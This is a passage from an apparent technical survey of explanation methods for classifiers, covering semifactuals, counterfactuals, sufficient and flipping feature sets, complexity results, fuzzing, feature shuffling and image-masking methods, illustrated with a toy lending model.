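G is the gain, or how much the person benefits from the new state, and P is that state's plausibility. Multiplying them prevents an implausible suggestion from scoring highly on gain alone. R rewards variety among the suggestions, with weight γ. Each suggestion must also be robust, meaning that inputs close to it also get the favourable decision.

Suppose a lender approves an applicant with an income of 80, a credit score of 500 and a loan of 35, giving them an approval score of 1.45. The loan could rise to 64 before the approval score reached 0. If the applicant's income might fall by 5 before they sign, a robust answer is a loan of 60.

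Unlike plain distance, gain has a sign, which shows whether a change is good or bad for the person. A larger loan is a gain for someone who wants one, while a longer working week is a loss for someone who wants time with their family. But someone has to specify these preferences for each person. S-GEN can also use causal equations, so that a suggestion to earn less changes the applicant's debt-to-income ratio too.

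In Kenny and Huang's own tests without causal equations, S-GEN on average beat adapted versions of DiCE, PIECE and DSER on gain, plausibility, robustness and variety across three datasets. With causal equations, 87% of its answers withstood an adversarial attack within a set radius, compared with 54% and 7% for two adapted recourse methods. A small user study, described later, supported the focus on favourable decisions.

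### Naming the feature that holds the class

A semifactual such as "even if you asked for $65,000, you would still be approved" leaves open why so large a change makes no difference. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, add the missing reason: "as you have a fair credit score". Their method, ISF, treats each feature k in turn as the key feature and searches for an x that does two things at once:

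maximise |x_k − q_k| and minimise Σ_{i≠k} |xᵢ − qᵢ|

The input x must stay in the query's class, and its probability under a model of the data must be neither unusually low nor unusually high. A genetic algorithm repeatedly varies a population of candidate inputs, keeps the better ones, and returns several that balance the two aims differently.

ISF then takes ten intermediate inputs along a straight line from the query to each candidate. At each one it computes SHAP values, which divide the classifier's output among the features, and keeps only the part due to each feature alone. A trend statistic from −1 (always falling) to 1 (always rising) summarises how each feature's contribution changes along the line. The method selects the candidate whose key feature's contribution falls most consistently, and identifies the other feature whose contribution rises most consistently as the one that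 keeps the class unchanged.

Aryal and Keane call this pattern a seesaw. They examined about 10,000 of the best semifactuals from eight earlier methods and found the pattern in 89% of them, even though those methods don't search for it.

Whether ISF can identify a feature depends on how the classifier combines its inputs. The imaginary lender adds them up, so a credit score of 500 contributes 5 points whatever the loan. If contributions are measured on the total score, none of the others rises as the loan grows, so ISF would identify no feature, although income and credit score plainly keep the total above 0. A rising SHAP value also doesn't show that the class would flip without the named feature. To check this directly, one could worsen that feature in the semifactual and see whether the class flips.

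### Changing only what is irrelevant

Alterfactuals answer a related question: what could change completely without bringing the input any closer to a different class? Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, define an alterfactual of x as an input a that maximises the distance d(x, a) while satisfying

f(a) = f(x) and d(a, B) = d(x, B)

where B is the decision boundary. An ordinary semifactual moves towards the boundary and stops short, whereas an alterfactual moves parallel to it. The intended message is "no matter what your gender is, the decision would not change". A counterfactual about income can't convey this, since gender may have mattered too.

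Mertes and colleagues trained an image generator with penalties for producing unrealistic pictures, changing the class, resembling the original, and changing the distance to the classifier's decision boundary. A neural network's boundary is hard to calculate, so they approximated it with a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that separates the network's internal features with a flat surface. They tested the generator on a network that distinguished ankle boots from sneakers with 96.7% accuracy. The generated alterfactuals kept their class 96.2% of the time and had an average similarity to the original of 0.32, where 1 means identical. The alterfactuals changed features such as the colour of a shoe or the width of a boot's shaft. The same architecture, trained to produce counterfactuals, flipped the class 87.7% of the time with a similarity of 0.90, and it added or removed the shaft.

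Keeping the distance fixed doesn't guarantee that the changed features are irrelevant. If the refused applicant's income rises from 40 to 90 and the loan from 70 to 110, the score is still −1.9, but only because two relevant changes cancel out. Mertes and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that an unchanged distance was a good indicator of irrelevance in their experiments.

### What the benchmarks found

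Aryal and Keane (2023) compared the three KLEOR variants, the local-region model and MDN on seven tabular datasets, using every case in turn as the query. MDN ranked first on three of the six measures, and all three concerned distance from the query. One of them was MDN's own scoring function, so ranking first on it is weak evidence that MDN is better. The KLEOR variants produced the semifactuals closest to the nearest unlike neighbour, which is what they optimise for. MDN did poorly on sparsity. On three datasets, all of its semifactuals differed from the query in at least three features. The local-region model consistently ranked second.

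In 2024 they asked whether the best semifactuals come from methods that use a counterfactual as a guide, and compared four methods that do with four that don't. They gave MDN a new scoring rule, which divides the old score by the number of features that differ. This table averages their normalised scores over the seven datasets, with higher values better in both columns:

| Method | Guided by a counterfactual | Distance from query | Sparsity |
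|---|---|---|---|
| S-GEN | no | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| C2C-VAE | yes | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Local-region model | no | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| DiCE (adapted) | yes | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| MDN (revised) | no | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| KLEOR (Attr-Sim) | yes | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| PIECE | yes | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| DSER | no | 0.03 | 0.94 |

Guided and unguided methods are mixed throughout the results, and Aryal and Keane answer their question with "NO". The trade-off between moving far from the original instance and changing few features is much clearer. DSER changes about one feature but barely moves the instance, while C2C-VAE moves it far by changing nearly every feature. DiCE, which Mothilal and colleagues designed for counterfactuals, is the best compromise on these two measures.

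The overall ranking, which also used plausibility, robustness and "confusability", put MDN first, C2C-VAE second and the local-region model third. MDN ranked first largely because of confusability, which penalises a semifactual for being close to the foil class. This penalty is in tension with the idea that a good semifactual lies near the boundary, and the 2023 benchmark had rewarded closeness to the nearest unlike neighbour. Different measures could easily change the ranking. S-GEN did much worse here than in its designers' tests, with a robustness of 0 on the credit-card data and 0.21 on the German credit data. KLEOR's robustness was 0 on six of the seven datasets, perhaps because a slight change to the query can change its nearest unlike neighbour.

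The 2026 experiments compared ISF with the best answer from these eight methods for each of about 38,000 queries from five datasets. Nearly all of ISF's semifactuals showed the seesaw pattern on four of the datasets, and the share was higher than for the older methods on all five. Since ISF selects for the pattern, this mainly confirms that the search works. The stronger result is that ISF also did better on sparsity and "trustworthiness" (belonging clearly to the query's class) on every dataset, and on distance and plausibility on most. Aryal and Keane say its main limitation is computing time when there are many features.

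### Safe changes that are not safe together

All these methods return individual inputs, and people may combine them wrongly. Doubling the refused applicant's income to 80 isn't enough for approval (the score is −0.3), and neither is halving the loan to 35 (−0.15), but with both changes the score is 1.45 and the lender approves. Someone who heard only the two semifactuals might wrongly conclude that neither income nor loan size matters.

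To see which changes are safe in combination, it helps to allow each feature just one alternative value. Let the income be 40 or 80, the loan 70 or 35, and the credit score 500 or 520:

| What changes | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.9 | refuse |
| Credit score | −1.7 | refuse |
| Income | −0.3 | refuse |
| Loan | −0.15 | refuse |
| Income and credit score | −0.1 | refuse |
| Loan and credit score | 0.05 | approve |
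| Income and loan | 1.45 | approve |
| All three | 1.65 | approve |

A flipping set is a set of features that can flip the class if they change while the others stay fixed. It is minimal if no smaller part of it can flip the class. The lender has two minimal flipping sets here, {income, loan} and {credit score, loan}. A sufficient set is a set of features whose current values guarantee the class, whatever values the other features take. The minimal sufficient sets here are {loan} and {income, credit score}. The lender refuses in all four rows where the loan is 70, so the loan alone is sufficient.

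Each of the sufficient sets shares a feature with each of the flipping sets, and Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that this always happens. If a sufficient set and a flipping set had no feature in common, changing the flipping set would flip the class while leaving the sufficient set unchanged. That is impossible, because an unchanged sufficient set guarantees the class. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every flipping set is sufficient. If it weren't, some change to the features outside it would flip the class, so those features would contain a flipping set that shares no feature with it.

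A set "hits" a collection of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that hit every flipping set, and vice versa. Ignatiev and colleagues derived this theorem from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults. A program that has found all the minimal sets of one kind can therefore work out all those of the other kind without querying the classifier again.

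The theorem reveals a mistake in the paper's example, a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a post. The tree predicts "reads" for a short post by a known author that starts a new thread, and the paper gives {short, new thread} as the only minimal sufficient set. But there are two minimal sets of changes that flip the prediction: making the post long, or making it a follow-up by an unknown author. The set {short, known author} also includes a feature changed by each, so by the theorem it is a minimal sufficient set too. The tree's rules confirm that it guarantees "reads".

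A feature that can flip the class by itself belongs to every sufficient set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal flipping set, so the same features appear across both kinds of minimal set. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), finding the flipping sets and then choosing the smallest set that contains at least one feature from each is often faster than searching for the smallest sufficient set directly.

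The duality covers "why X rather than anything else?" but not "why X rather than Y?" when there are other alternatives besides Y. The sets also depend on which values the features may take. If income, credit score and loan could take any value, changing just one of them could turn the refusal into an approval (income to 87.5, credit score to 690 or loan to 32). The only set sufficient to guarantee the refusal would then contain all three features, which would be true but useless as an explanation.

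Ignatiev and colleagues enumerated every minimal sufficient set and every minimal flipping set for each case in six datasets, using classifiers made of many small decision trees. This took between 0.1 and 2.9 seconds per case on average for five of the datasets, and 17 seconds for German credit data, where a typical case had 59 sufficient sets and 67 flipping sets. Flipping sets were generally smaller, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 features, so they are easier to read.

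They also listed small flipping sets for a classifier that distinguished real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a real 6, changing any one of several pixels near the edge flipped the class. The image generator sometimes left grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to rely on them.

### How hard the best answer is to find

Alfano and colleagues illustrate the search for the largest semifactual with an imaginary hiring system. It records whether a candidate wants to work part-time, asks for less than $5,000 a month, and would work on site. It rejects only candidates who want part-time work and ask for $5,000 or more. Written as a formula, it hires if

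−2 × part-time + 2 × low salary + 0 × on site + 1 ≥ 0

where each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A full-time, on-site candidate with a low salary request gets the job. Two semifactuals tie for the most changes: the company would still hire the candidate even if they worked remotely and asked for the higher salary, or even if they worked remotely and part-time. Changing all three features would bring a rejection.

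The minimal sufficient sets here are {full-time} and {low salary}. Each of the two semifactuals keeps one set and changes every other feature. The place of work belongs to neither set, so changing it alone would give an alterfactual. Alfano and colleagues break such ties between semifactuals by letting users rank the features they would rather change. A candidate who cares more about pay than about hours would get the semifactual with the higher salary.

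With three features, a program can try all eight combinations. With fifty yes-or-no features there are more than a quadrillion, so it matters whether a shortcut exists. The answer depends on the kind of classifier. A perceptron compares a weighted sum with a cut-off, as the lender and the hiring system do. A free binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that never asks about the same feature twice on one path, and decision trees are a special case. A neural network has one or more layers of units between input and output. These are the results for yes-or-no features, as Alfano and colleagues and Artelt and colleagues give them:

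| Question | Perceptron | Free binary decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the class? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Can at least k features change without a flip? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems this fast in every case, and most researchers believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. A program can easily check a proposed semifactual by running the classifier on that one input. Checking a proposed sufficient set is harder, because the class must stay the same for every combination of values the remaining features can take.

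For perceptrons, Alfano and colleagues find the largest semifactual with a greedy procedure. It changes features one at a time, starting with those that push the score least towards the boundary, and stops before the class flips. In the hiring example, it would first change the place of work, which doesn't push the score towards the boundary, and then one of the other two features.

They conclude that perceptrons and decision diagrams are strictly more interpretable than neural networks, assuming that a model is more interpretable if a computer can answer such questions about it faster. This is a narrow definition, because a person still can't read a perceptron with a thousand features, even though the greedy procedure handles it easily.

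Finding the smallest counterfactual is easy for a perceptron, but it becomes NP-complete if a neural network judges whether each changed input is plausible. For decision trees, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can list every minimal flipping set in polynomial time, which is not true of minimal sufficient sets.

Even a nearly optimal answer is hard to compute. Artelt and colleagues studied Wachter and colleagues' objective for neural networks with a single hidden layer, sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, all with yes-or-no features. They showed that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. Nobody has done the same analysis for semifactuals, and little is known about continuous features such as income.

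These are worst-case results, so a typical query may not be hard. Ignatiev and colleagues' programs enumerated every minimal set for tree ensembles, usually within seconds, although finding the smallest counterfactual for tree ensembles is NP-hard in general. The results rule out a fast method that always finds the best answer. Artelt and colleagues suggest aiming for a reasonably good explanation instead of the closest counterfactual or the most distant semifactual. This sacrifices little for a semifactual, because "even if you earned 80" is still true when "even if you earned 87" would be too.

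## What can be learned by randomising or breaking features?

A program can use fuzzing instead of searching for the nearest or most distant input if a reasonably good explanation is enough. Software testers used fuzzing on ordinary programs for more than two decades before anyone tried it on neural networks.

### From crashes to flips

In 1990, Barton Miller and two colleagues reported that random strings of characters had crashed between a quarter and a third of the Unix utilities they tested. These crashes were clearly faults, because a program shouldn't crash on any input. Faults in neural networks are rarely so obvious. The networks assign a class to every input, even pure noise, so testers usually look for a change that shouldn't affect the class but does, such as a slight difference in brightness.

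Many modern fuzzers also record which parts of a program's code each input runs, and build on the inputs that reach new code. This doesn't work for neural networks, because nearly every input runs the same code. TensorFuzz, which Odena, Olsson and colleagues presented in 2019, compares the network's internal activations instead. An input counts as new if its activations are far enough from those of every input TensorFuzz has kept. DLFuzz, from 2018, uses gradients to alter an image's pixels so that the scores of other classes rise and more of the network's units become active.

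The basic loop is the same in all of these programs:

1. Pick an input from a pool, which at the start may hold only the query.
2. Alter it, for example by adding noise to its features.
3. Run the classifier on the altered copy.
4. Record the copy and its class, and mark it as a flip if the class differs from the query's.
5. Choose the next alteration. A guided fuzzer adds promising copies to the pool and alters them further, while a purely random one goes back to the query every time.

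Every altered copy that changes the classification is a candidate counterfactual, though seldom a sparse one, because random noise changes every feature a little. Suppose one altered copy of the lender's refused application (income 40, credit score 500, loan 70) has an income of 75, a credit score of 510 and a loan of 50. The classifier gives this copy a score of 0.6, so the lender approves it. The program can now reset the features to their original values one at a time, as DiCE does after its search. With the credit score back at 500, the lender still approves, but resetting either the income or the loan brings back the refusal. The sparser counterfactual is therefore "if you earned 75 and asked for 50, the lender would approve".

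Every copy that keeps its original class is a semifactual, and a long run of such copies supports the broader claim that the class would still be the same.

### Steering the fuzzer with explanations

Most random changes to an input fall on parts that hardly matter to its classification. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) uses explanations to direct changes to the parts that do matter. It redraws a handwritten digit as curves shaped by a few control points, then moves one point at a time. The result still looks like handwriting, which it would not if pixel noise were added instead.

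To choose the point, the program computes a heatmap H, which rates each pixel's influence on the prediction from 0 to 1. It groups the pixels around the control points and gives each point k the weight

w_k = Σ H(p) / max(1, distance from p to k)

where the sum runs over the pixels p in its group. Points with higher weights are more likely to be picked. The program then moves the chosen point towards the centre of the bright area in its group, runs the classifier, and repeats with a new heatmap until the class flips or the moves run out.

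Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,977 digits that a network had classified correctly, and compared it with DeepJanus, an older program that picks both the point and the direction at random. One version of XMutant used the heatmap only to pick the point, which separates the two kinds of guidance. These are the shares of digits that had flipped, with heatmaps from a method called SmoothGrad:

| Moves per digit | Random point and direction (DeepJanus) | Heatmap picks the point | Heatmap picks the point and the direction |
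|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 11% | 44% |
| 200 | 15% | 24% | 77% |
| 500 | 43% | 55% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 78% | 99% |

Most of the gain comes from knowing in which direction to change the features. Knowing which features to change helps only a little if the program then changes them at random. The results also modestly support the heatmaps, since a heatmap unrelated to the classifier's behaviour would not have led to flips any sooner.

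The paper's figure of "up to 7×" faster compares the areas under the failure curves over the first 100 moves, so it leaves out the time spent on heatmaps. Most explanation methods were still faster with that time included, but LIME was too slow to be practical.

In 174 film reviews, the program replaced words with synonyms or added a synonym, for instance turning "promptly" into "promptly and quickly". After 100 changes per review, the best versions flipped the classification of 76% of the reviews, compared with 32% for DeepJanus.

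A changed classification is an error only if the correct label stayed the same. Ten people looked at samples of the misclassified digits and recognised about 90% of XMutant's as digits, but only about 70% as the original digit. For the remaining roughly 30%, the network may have been right to change its answer, or there may have been no right answer, so the 99% overstates how often XMutant exposed a mistake. People recognised fewer of DeepJanus's samples, both as digits and as the original digit, so XMutant still leads after this correction.

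Images that a tester would discard can be useful as explanations. If a 3 has changed so much that the classifier labels it an 8 and people also read it as an 8, it is a good answer to "why 3 rather than 8?". If the classifier's label changes but people still read the image as a 3, it is closer to an adversarial example.

Chen and colleagues also compared XMutant with programs that alter pixels directly. XMutant flipped the classification of 74% of the digits and DLFuzz 60%, and XMutant's images stayed closer to real digits. DeepXplore, which in this test added noise only in the upper-left corner, flipped 44 of 2,000 (2.2%).

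### What a run without flips supports

Suppose a fraction p of the copies a random fuzzer could produce would flip. The chance that n independent copies all keep the class is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300 and p = 0.01, this is 0.049. So if 300 independent copies produce no flip, the flip rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 copies.

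This limit holds only for the sampling scheme that produced the copies. If a program adds normally distributed noise to the refused application, with standard deviations of 5 for income, 20 for credit score and 5 for the loan, only about one copy in four million is approved, and a run of 300 will almost certainly contain no approvals. With standard deviations of 20, 50 and 10, nearly 4% of copies are approved, or about 11 in 300. The statement "the lender would still refuse" is therefore incomplete without the range of changes it covers.

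Random changes can also miss a counterfactual very close to the query. If the score is roughly linear around the query, a random change to d features typically moves the score only 1/√d as much as an equally large change in the most effective direction. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is 1/28. An image can therefore keep its class through thousands of random alterations even though a much smaller directed change would flip it, which is why random testing misses adversarial examples.

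A steered fuzzer is better at finding such flips, so it is the better choice for finding a counterfactual. But if it finds none, the 1% limit doesn't apply, because its copies are not independent draws from a fixed scheme. Independent copies are therefore better for estimating how often the classification would still be X.

Neither randomising nor breaking features amounts to proof. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes testing, which runs a network on many cases, from verification, which either proves that a property holds or finds a case that violates it. Verification could prove that no change within a given range flips the class, but the techniques available in 2018 handled only small networks or gave approximate answers. Testing works on networks of any size but can't guarantee that the property holds.

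### Rules that keep the class

Sampling can also show which features are enough to keep the class. In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had earlier developed LIME, search for a rule that nearly always preserves the prediction. A rule A is a list of conditions that the query x meets, such as "the loan is 70". Its precision is

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z meets A)

where z is an altered copy drawn from some distribution. The rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, often 95%. Because the program estimates precision from samples, it keeps sampling until it is confident enough that the rule passes. The search starts from an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and spends most of its samples on the most promising candidates. Among rules that pass, it prefers those with high coverage, meaning that they apply to many inputs.

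An anchor is a sufficient set that may have exceptions. In the earlier example, the applicant's income could be 40 or 80, the loan 70 or 35, and the credit score 500 or 520. If all eight combinations are equally likely, "the loan is 70" has a precision of 100%, as any sufficient set does. "The income is 40" has a precision of 75%, because one of the four combinations with that income leads to approval (a loan of 35 and a credit score of 520).

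Suppose that only one application in twenty asks for 35. The precision of "the income is 40" rises to 97.5%, enough for an anchor at the usual threshold, although the lender's formula has not changed. An anchor therefore describes the classifier on a particular population of inputs, and people who meet the rule but differ from that population may get a different decision.

People also write rules of this kind by hand. Linja (2023), in *Explicit Rule Learning*, trains users of AI systems with one-page "rule cards". Each card states a rule about the system's behaviour and how reliable it is, with examples of where it holds and where it fails. An anchor explains one query, whereas a rule card is meant to help users predict the system's behaviour in new situations.

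### Breaking one feature

"Breaking a feature" has no settled technical definition, but people who train users have similar exercises under other names. *Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) presents the Cognitive Tutorial, a lesson about how an AI system behaves, as an explanation that doesn't require an algorithm. Linja lists several formats for such tutorials, including inducing errors and showing sequences of semifactuals and counterfactuals. For the refused applicant, a sequence might show refusals at incomes of 50, 65 and 80, then an approval at 87.5.

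In machine learning, the most common way to break a feature is to shuffle its values across the dataset. The resulting drop in the model's accuracy measures the feature's importance. If shuffling income lowers accuracy from 90% to 75%, income has an importance of 15 percentage points. Leo Breiman introduced this method in 2001 for random forests, which are classifiers made of many decision trees.

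This figure is an average over all records, so it doesn't show how shuffling affects any one query. Changes can also cancel out in the average. If shuffling turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same even though twenty classifications changed.

For a single query, a program can replace a feature's value with values from other records and count how often the classification changes. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant but would approve them for any loan up to 32. If ten other applicants asked for loans of 20, 25, 30, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 75 and 90, three of the ten replacements would change the decision.

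A program can also draw the new value conditionally, using only records whose other features are similar. If applicants with a similar income and credit score to the query's asked for 45, 60 and 65, none of these values flips the refusal. Both results are correct, but they describe different changes. An applicant who is free to borrow less cares about the loans of 20 to 30, whether or not similar people ask for so little. Conditional draws make more sense for features that the others constrain, such as years of employment, which a person's age limits.

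### When either of two features is enough

Breaking features one at a time can fail completely if they are redundant. Take a classifier that says yes if A or B is present, and a query that has both. Here breaking a feature means removing it, and a classifier that requires both A and B is included for comparison:

| Removed from the query | "A or B" | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes |
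| A | yes | no |
| B | yes | no |
| A and B | no | no |

With the "A or B" classifier, removing either feature alone gives a true semifactual. Together, these semifactuals mislead in the same way as the lender's semifactuals about income and loan, because they suggest that neither feature matters when A and B are the only features that do. The only minimal flipping set is {A, B}, and each feature is sufficient without the other. Anchors could therefore return "A is present" as a rule with 100% precision, but this rule doesn't show that B is also sufficient.

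Replacing both values at random makes the dependence harder to see than removing them does. If A and B are each absent from half of the records, independent draws remove both in only a quarter of the copies. If each is absent from 10% of the records, the draws remove both in only 1% of the copies, and there is about a 5% chance that none of 300 copies flips.

Breaking every pair or triple of features separately takes many tests, since twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Software testers use fewer tests by altering many features in each one. If each of the twenty features is either intact or broken, eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover all four possible states of every pair, including the one where both features are broken. But a test that breaks both also breaks other features, so if the classification flips, the test doesn't show which features were responsible.

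Testers of ordinary software have the same problem when a program fails and they need to find the faulty lines. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (2019) adapts their solution to classifiers. The idea is to score each element by how closely it is associated with failures. One widely used score, which testers borrowed from a 1957 study of the distribution of soles and related fish around Japan, is

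(tests in which k was broken and the class flipped) / √(tests with a flip × tests in which k was broken)

Adding an irrelevant feature C to the "A or B" example gives eight combinations of intact and broken features to test. Two of them flip the class. A and B each score 0.71 and C scores 0.35, so the two features that matter rank above the one that doesn't. Breaking the features one at a time would never have flipped the class, so it could not have distinguished A and B from C.

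### Impossible cases

Shuffling a column can produce combinations of features that don't occur in real records. If a file contains each applicant's income and the income tax they paid, shuffling the tax column can produce someone who earned 40 and paid 60 in tax. The training data contained no such person, so the classifier's output for them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou made this criticism in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021). They simulated data in which they knew how much each feature mattered. Shuffling exaggerated the importance of correlated features in random forests and neural networks, because these models behave erratically where they have no data. A linear model did not have this problem because the simulated relationship was also linear, so the model extrapolated correctly.

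Shuffling one of two strongly correlated features produces many records with combinations of values that are rare in the real data. Suppose two normally distributed features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.1), or 0.45. Shuffling one of them removes the correlation and raises this to √2, or 1.41. The features differ by more than 1.34, three times the original standard deviation of their difference, in about 0.3% of the real records but 34% of the shuffled ones.

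Hooker, Mentch and Zhou recommend drawing the feature conditionally on the others, or else retraining the model after removing or shuffling the feature. Both take extra modelling, and both change what is being measured. If A and B always occur together and the classifier uses only A, then drawing A conditionally on B never changes it, so A appears irrelevant even though it determines every output. Retraining shows how well a new model could perform without the feature. But the refused applicant is asking about the lender's current model, and a retrained one may have a quite different decision boundary.

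Defenders of shuffling reply that a classifier's outputs for impossible inputs still help to show which features it uses. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Hugh Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. An engineer can use an impossible record to test whether a classifier uses a certain column, because if changing that column flips the classification, the column affects the output.

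The defence is weaker when the result is used to explain a decision to someone. "If you had earned 40 and paid 60 in tax, the lender would have approved" may be true of the formula, but it doesn't describe any real applicant. Runs in which the classification never flips have the same weakness if most of the altered copies are impossible, because the classifier's stability on those copies is poor evidence about real applicants. Conditional draws are then safer, provided they still change the feature enough to test it. Images raise the same problem, because a photograph partly covered by a grey square may be as unlike the classifier's training data as a taxpayer who paid more than they earned.

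## What does deleting part of an image show?

The usual way to test a feature of a photograph is to cover part of the picture, since there are no columns to shuffle as there are in a table. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position, to find out whether the network had located the object or was relying on its surroundings. One photograph shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The top label stayed "pomeranian" at most positions, but it became "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible.

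Covering the face therefore gives a counterfactual, and covering most other places gives a semifactual. However, the program moves only one square, and its size is fixed. If a picture contains two dogs and either is enough for the label, a small square can't change the label wherever it is placed, just as breaking A or B alone never changed the output of the "A or B" classifier. A square large enough to cover both dogs also covers whatever lies between them.

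### Letting the program choose the shape

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replaced the sliding square with a mask m, which gives each pixel a value from 0 (delete) to 1 (keep). Deleting a pixel means replacing it with an average colour, with noise or with a blurred version. If Φ(x, m) is the masked image and f_c is the classifier's score for class c, their "deletion game" solves

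min over m: λ · Σ(1 − m) + f_c(Φ(x, m))

The first term measures how much of the image the mask deletes, and the second is the score that remains. The "preservation game" looks for the smallest part that keeps the score high:

min over m: λ · Σ m − f_c(Φ(x, m))

Gradient descent solves both in about 300 steps per image. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the deletion mask covered a spoon. Hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar of sauce did, probably because the training pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. If so, the spoon is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the class in the training data but doesn't define it.

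*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) names two kinds of region: the smallest destroying region, which is the smallest part of an image whose removal prevents a confident classification, and the smallest sufficient region, which is the smallest part that allows one by itself. If removing a destroying region also changes the class, the result is a counterfactual. Keeping only a sufficient region gives a semifactual: "Even if everything else were gone, this would still be a seal." When the sufficient region is smaller, more of the image can be removed without changing the class.

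In Dabkowski and Gal's picture of seals, part of one whiskered face was enough for the classifier to recognize seals with over 90% confidence. The region that had to be deleted to prevent recognition was much larger, because it had to include all the evidence for seals. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), however, reports that deletion generally needs fewer pixels than preservation. These results are compatible, because an image with one decisive detail needs less deletion than an image with several seals.

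Ignatiev and colleagues' theorem, that every sufficient set shares a feature with every flipping set, doesn't apply to these regions. Their sufficient sets guarantee the class whatever the other features are, whereas a sufficient region has been tested only with everything else removed. The Pomeranian's fur might be enough for "pomeranian" when everything else is hidden, including the ball, even though covering only the face gives "tennis ball". The fur would then be a sufficient region and the face a destroying region, with no pixels in common.

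Dabkowski and Gal looked for one region that does both jobs, by minimising

λ₁ · roughness(m) + λ₂ · size(m) − log f_c(Φ(x, m)) + λ₃ · f_c(Φ(x, 1 − m))^λ₄

The third term rewards a high score when only the region is kept, and the fourth rewards a low score when only the region is removed. A second network, trained on 250,000 images, produces the masks directly at more than a hundred images per second, so the problem doesn't have to be solved again for each picture. The weights on the terms still have to balance the region's size against the score. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids this by finding the best mask for each of several fixed areas, then choosing the smallest area whose mask reaches a set score.

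Free-form masks can also become adversarial examples. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's trials, the mask formed structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp shapes to the sky and left intact the pole it should have deleted. They made such masks harder to produce by enlarging the mask from a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells, penalising roughness and shifting the mask slightly at random. They then simplified the finished masks and applied them to 5,000 images with all three kinds of deletion. The scores fell quickly with each kind, so the masks did not depend on just one.

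### Removing segments until the class flips

Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, introduced SEDC, a search that needs only the classifier's output scores and not its slopes:

1. Divide the image into segments, for instance groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
2. Remove each segment on its own, for instance by painting it in the image's average colour, and run the classifier. If any removal flips the class, stop.
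3. Otherwise, take the combination that lowered the original class's score the most, among those the search has not yet extended.
4. Add each remaining segment to it in turn and run the classifier on every new combination.
5. If any of these flips the class, stop and return the one with the largest drop in score. If none does, go back to step 3.

A photograph of a chihuahua had 37 segments. Removing two of them, near the nose, changed the classifier's label to "French bulldog". Finding this pair took at least 73 runs of the classifier, 37 for single segments and 36 for pairs.

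A variant, SEDC-T, searches for segments whose removal changes the classification to a chosen alternative, the foil. It favours removals that bring the foil's score closest to or furthest above that of the current class. To change the label of one picture from "military uniform" to "suit", the search removed segments that included the name tag, medal ribbons and buttons. To change it to "bow tie", the search again removed ribbons and a button but left the bow tie in place.

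SEDC's greedy search doesn't guarantee that every removed segment is necessary. On 100 pictures of cats, Vermeire and Martens looked for a smaller subset of the removed segments that would also change the class. They found none in 96 cases, found one in 2 cases, and ran out of time in the other 2. They also tried removing the same number of top-ranked segments from other methods, which changed the class in 49% of cases with LIME's ranking and 62% with SHAP's. A list of important segments therefore often isn't a counterfactual. SEDC's rate was 100%, but this is true by construction. SEDC took 2.8 seconds on average, against 26 for LIME and 35 for SHAP.

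SEDC-T can also help diagnose errors. Vermeire and Martens ran it on 2,121 misclassified images with the correct class as the foil, and it reached that class within 15 seconds for 86% of them. In a picture of a beacon labelled "missile", removing a patch of cloud that resembled an exhaust plume changed the label to "beacon". The search often failed on pictures of a computer mouse labelled "desk" or "desktop computer". In one of them, the classifier didn't output "mouse" even after the program had removed everything except the mouse.

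Deleting part of an image can only remove evidence, so it can't answer every "why X rather than Y?" question. In the arthropod example, a bee has a stinger and an extra pair of wings that a fly lacks, and deleting part of a fly's image can't add them.

### Finding the smallest region that is enough

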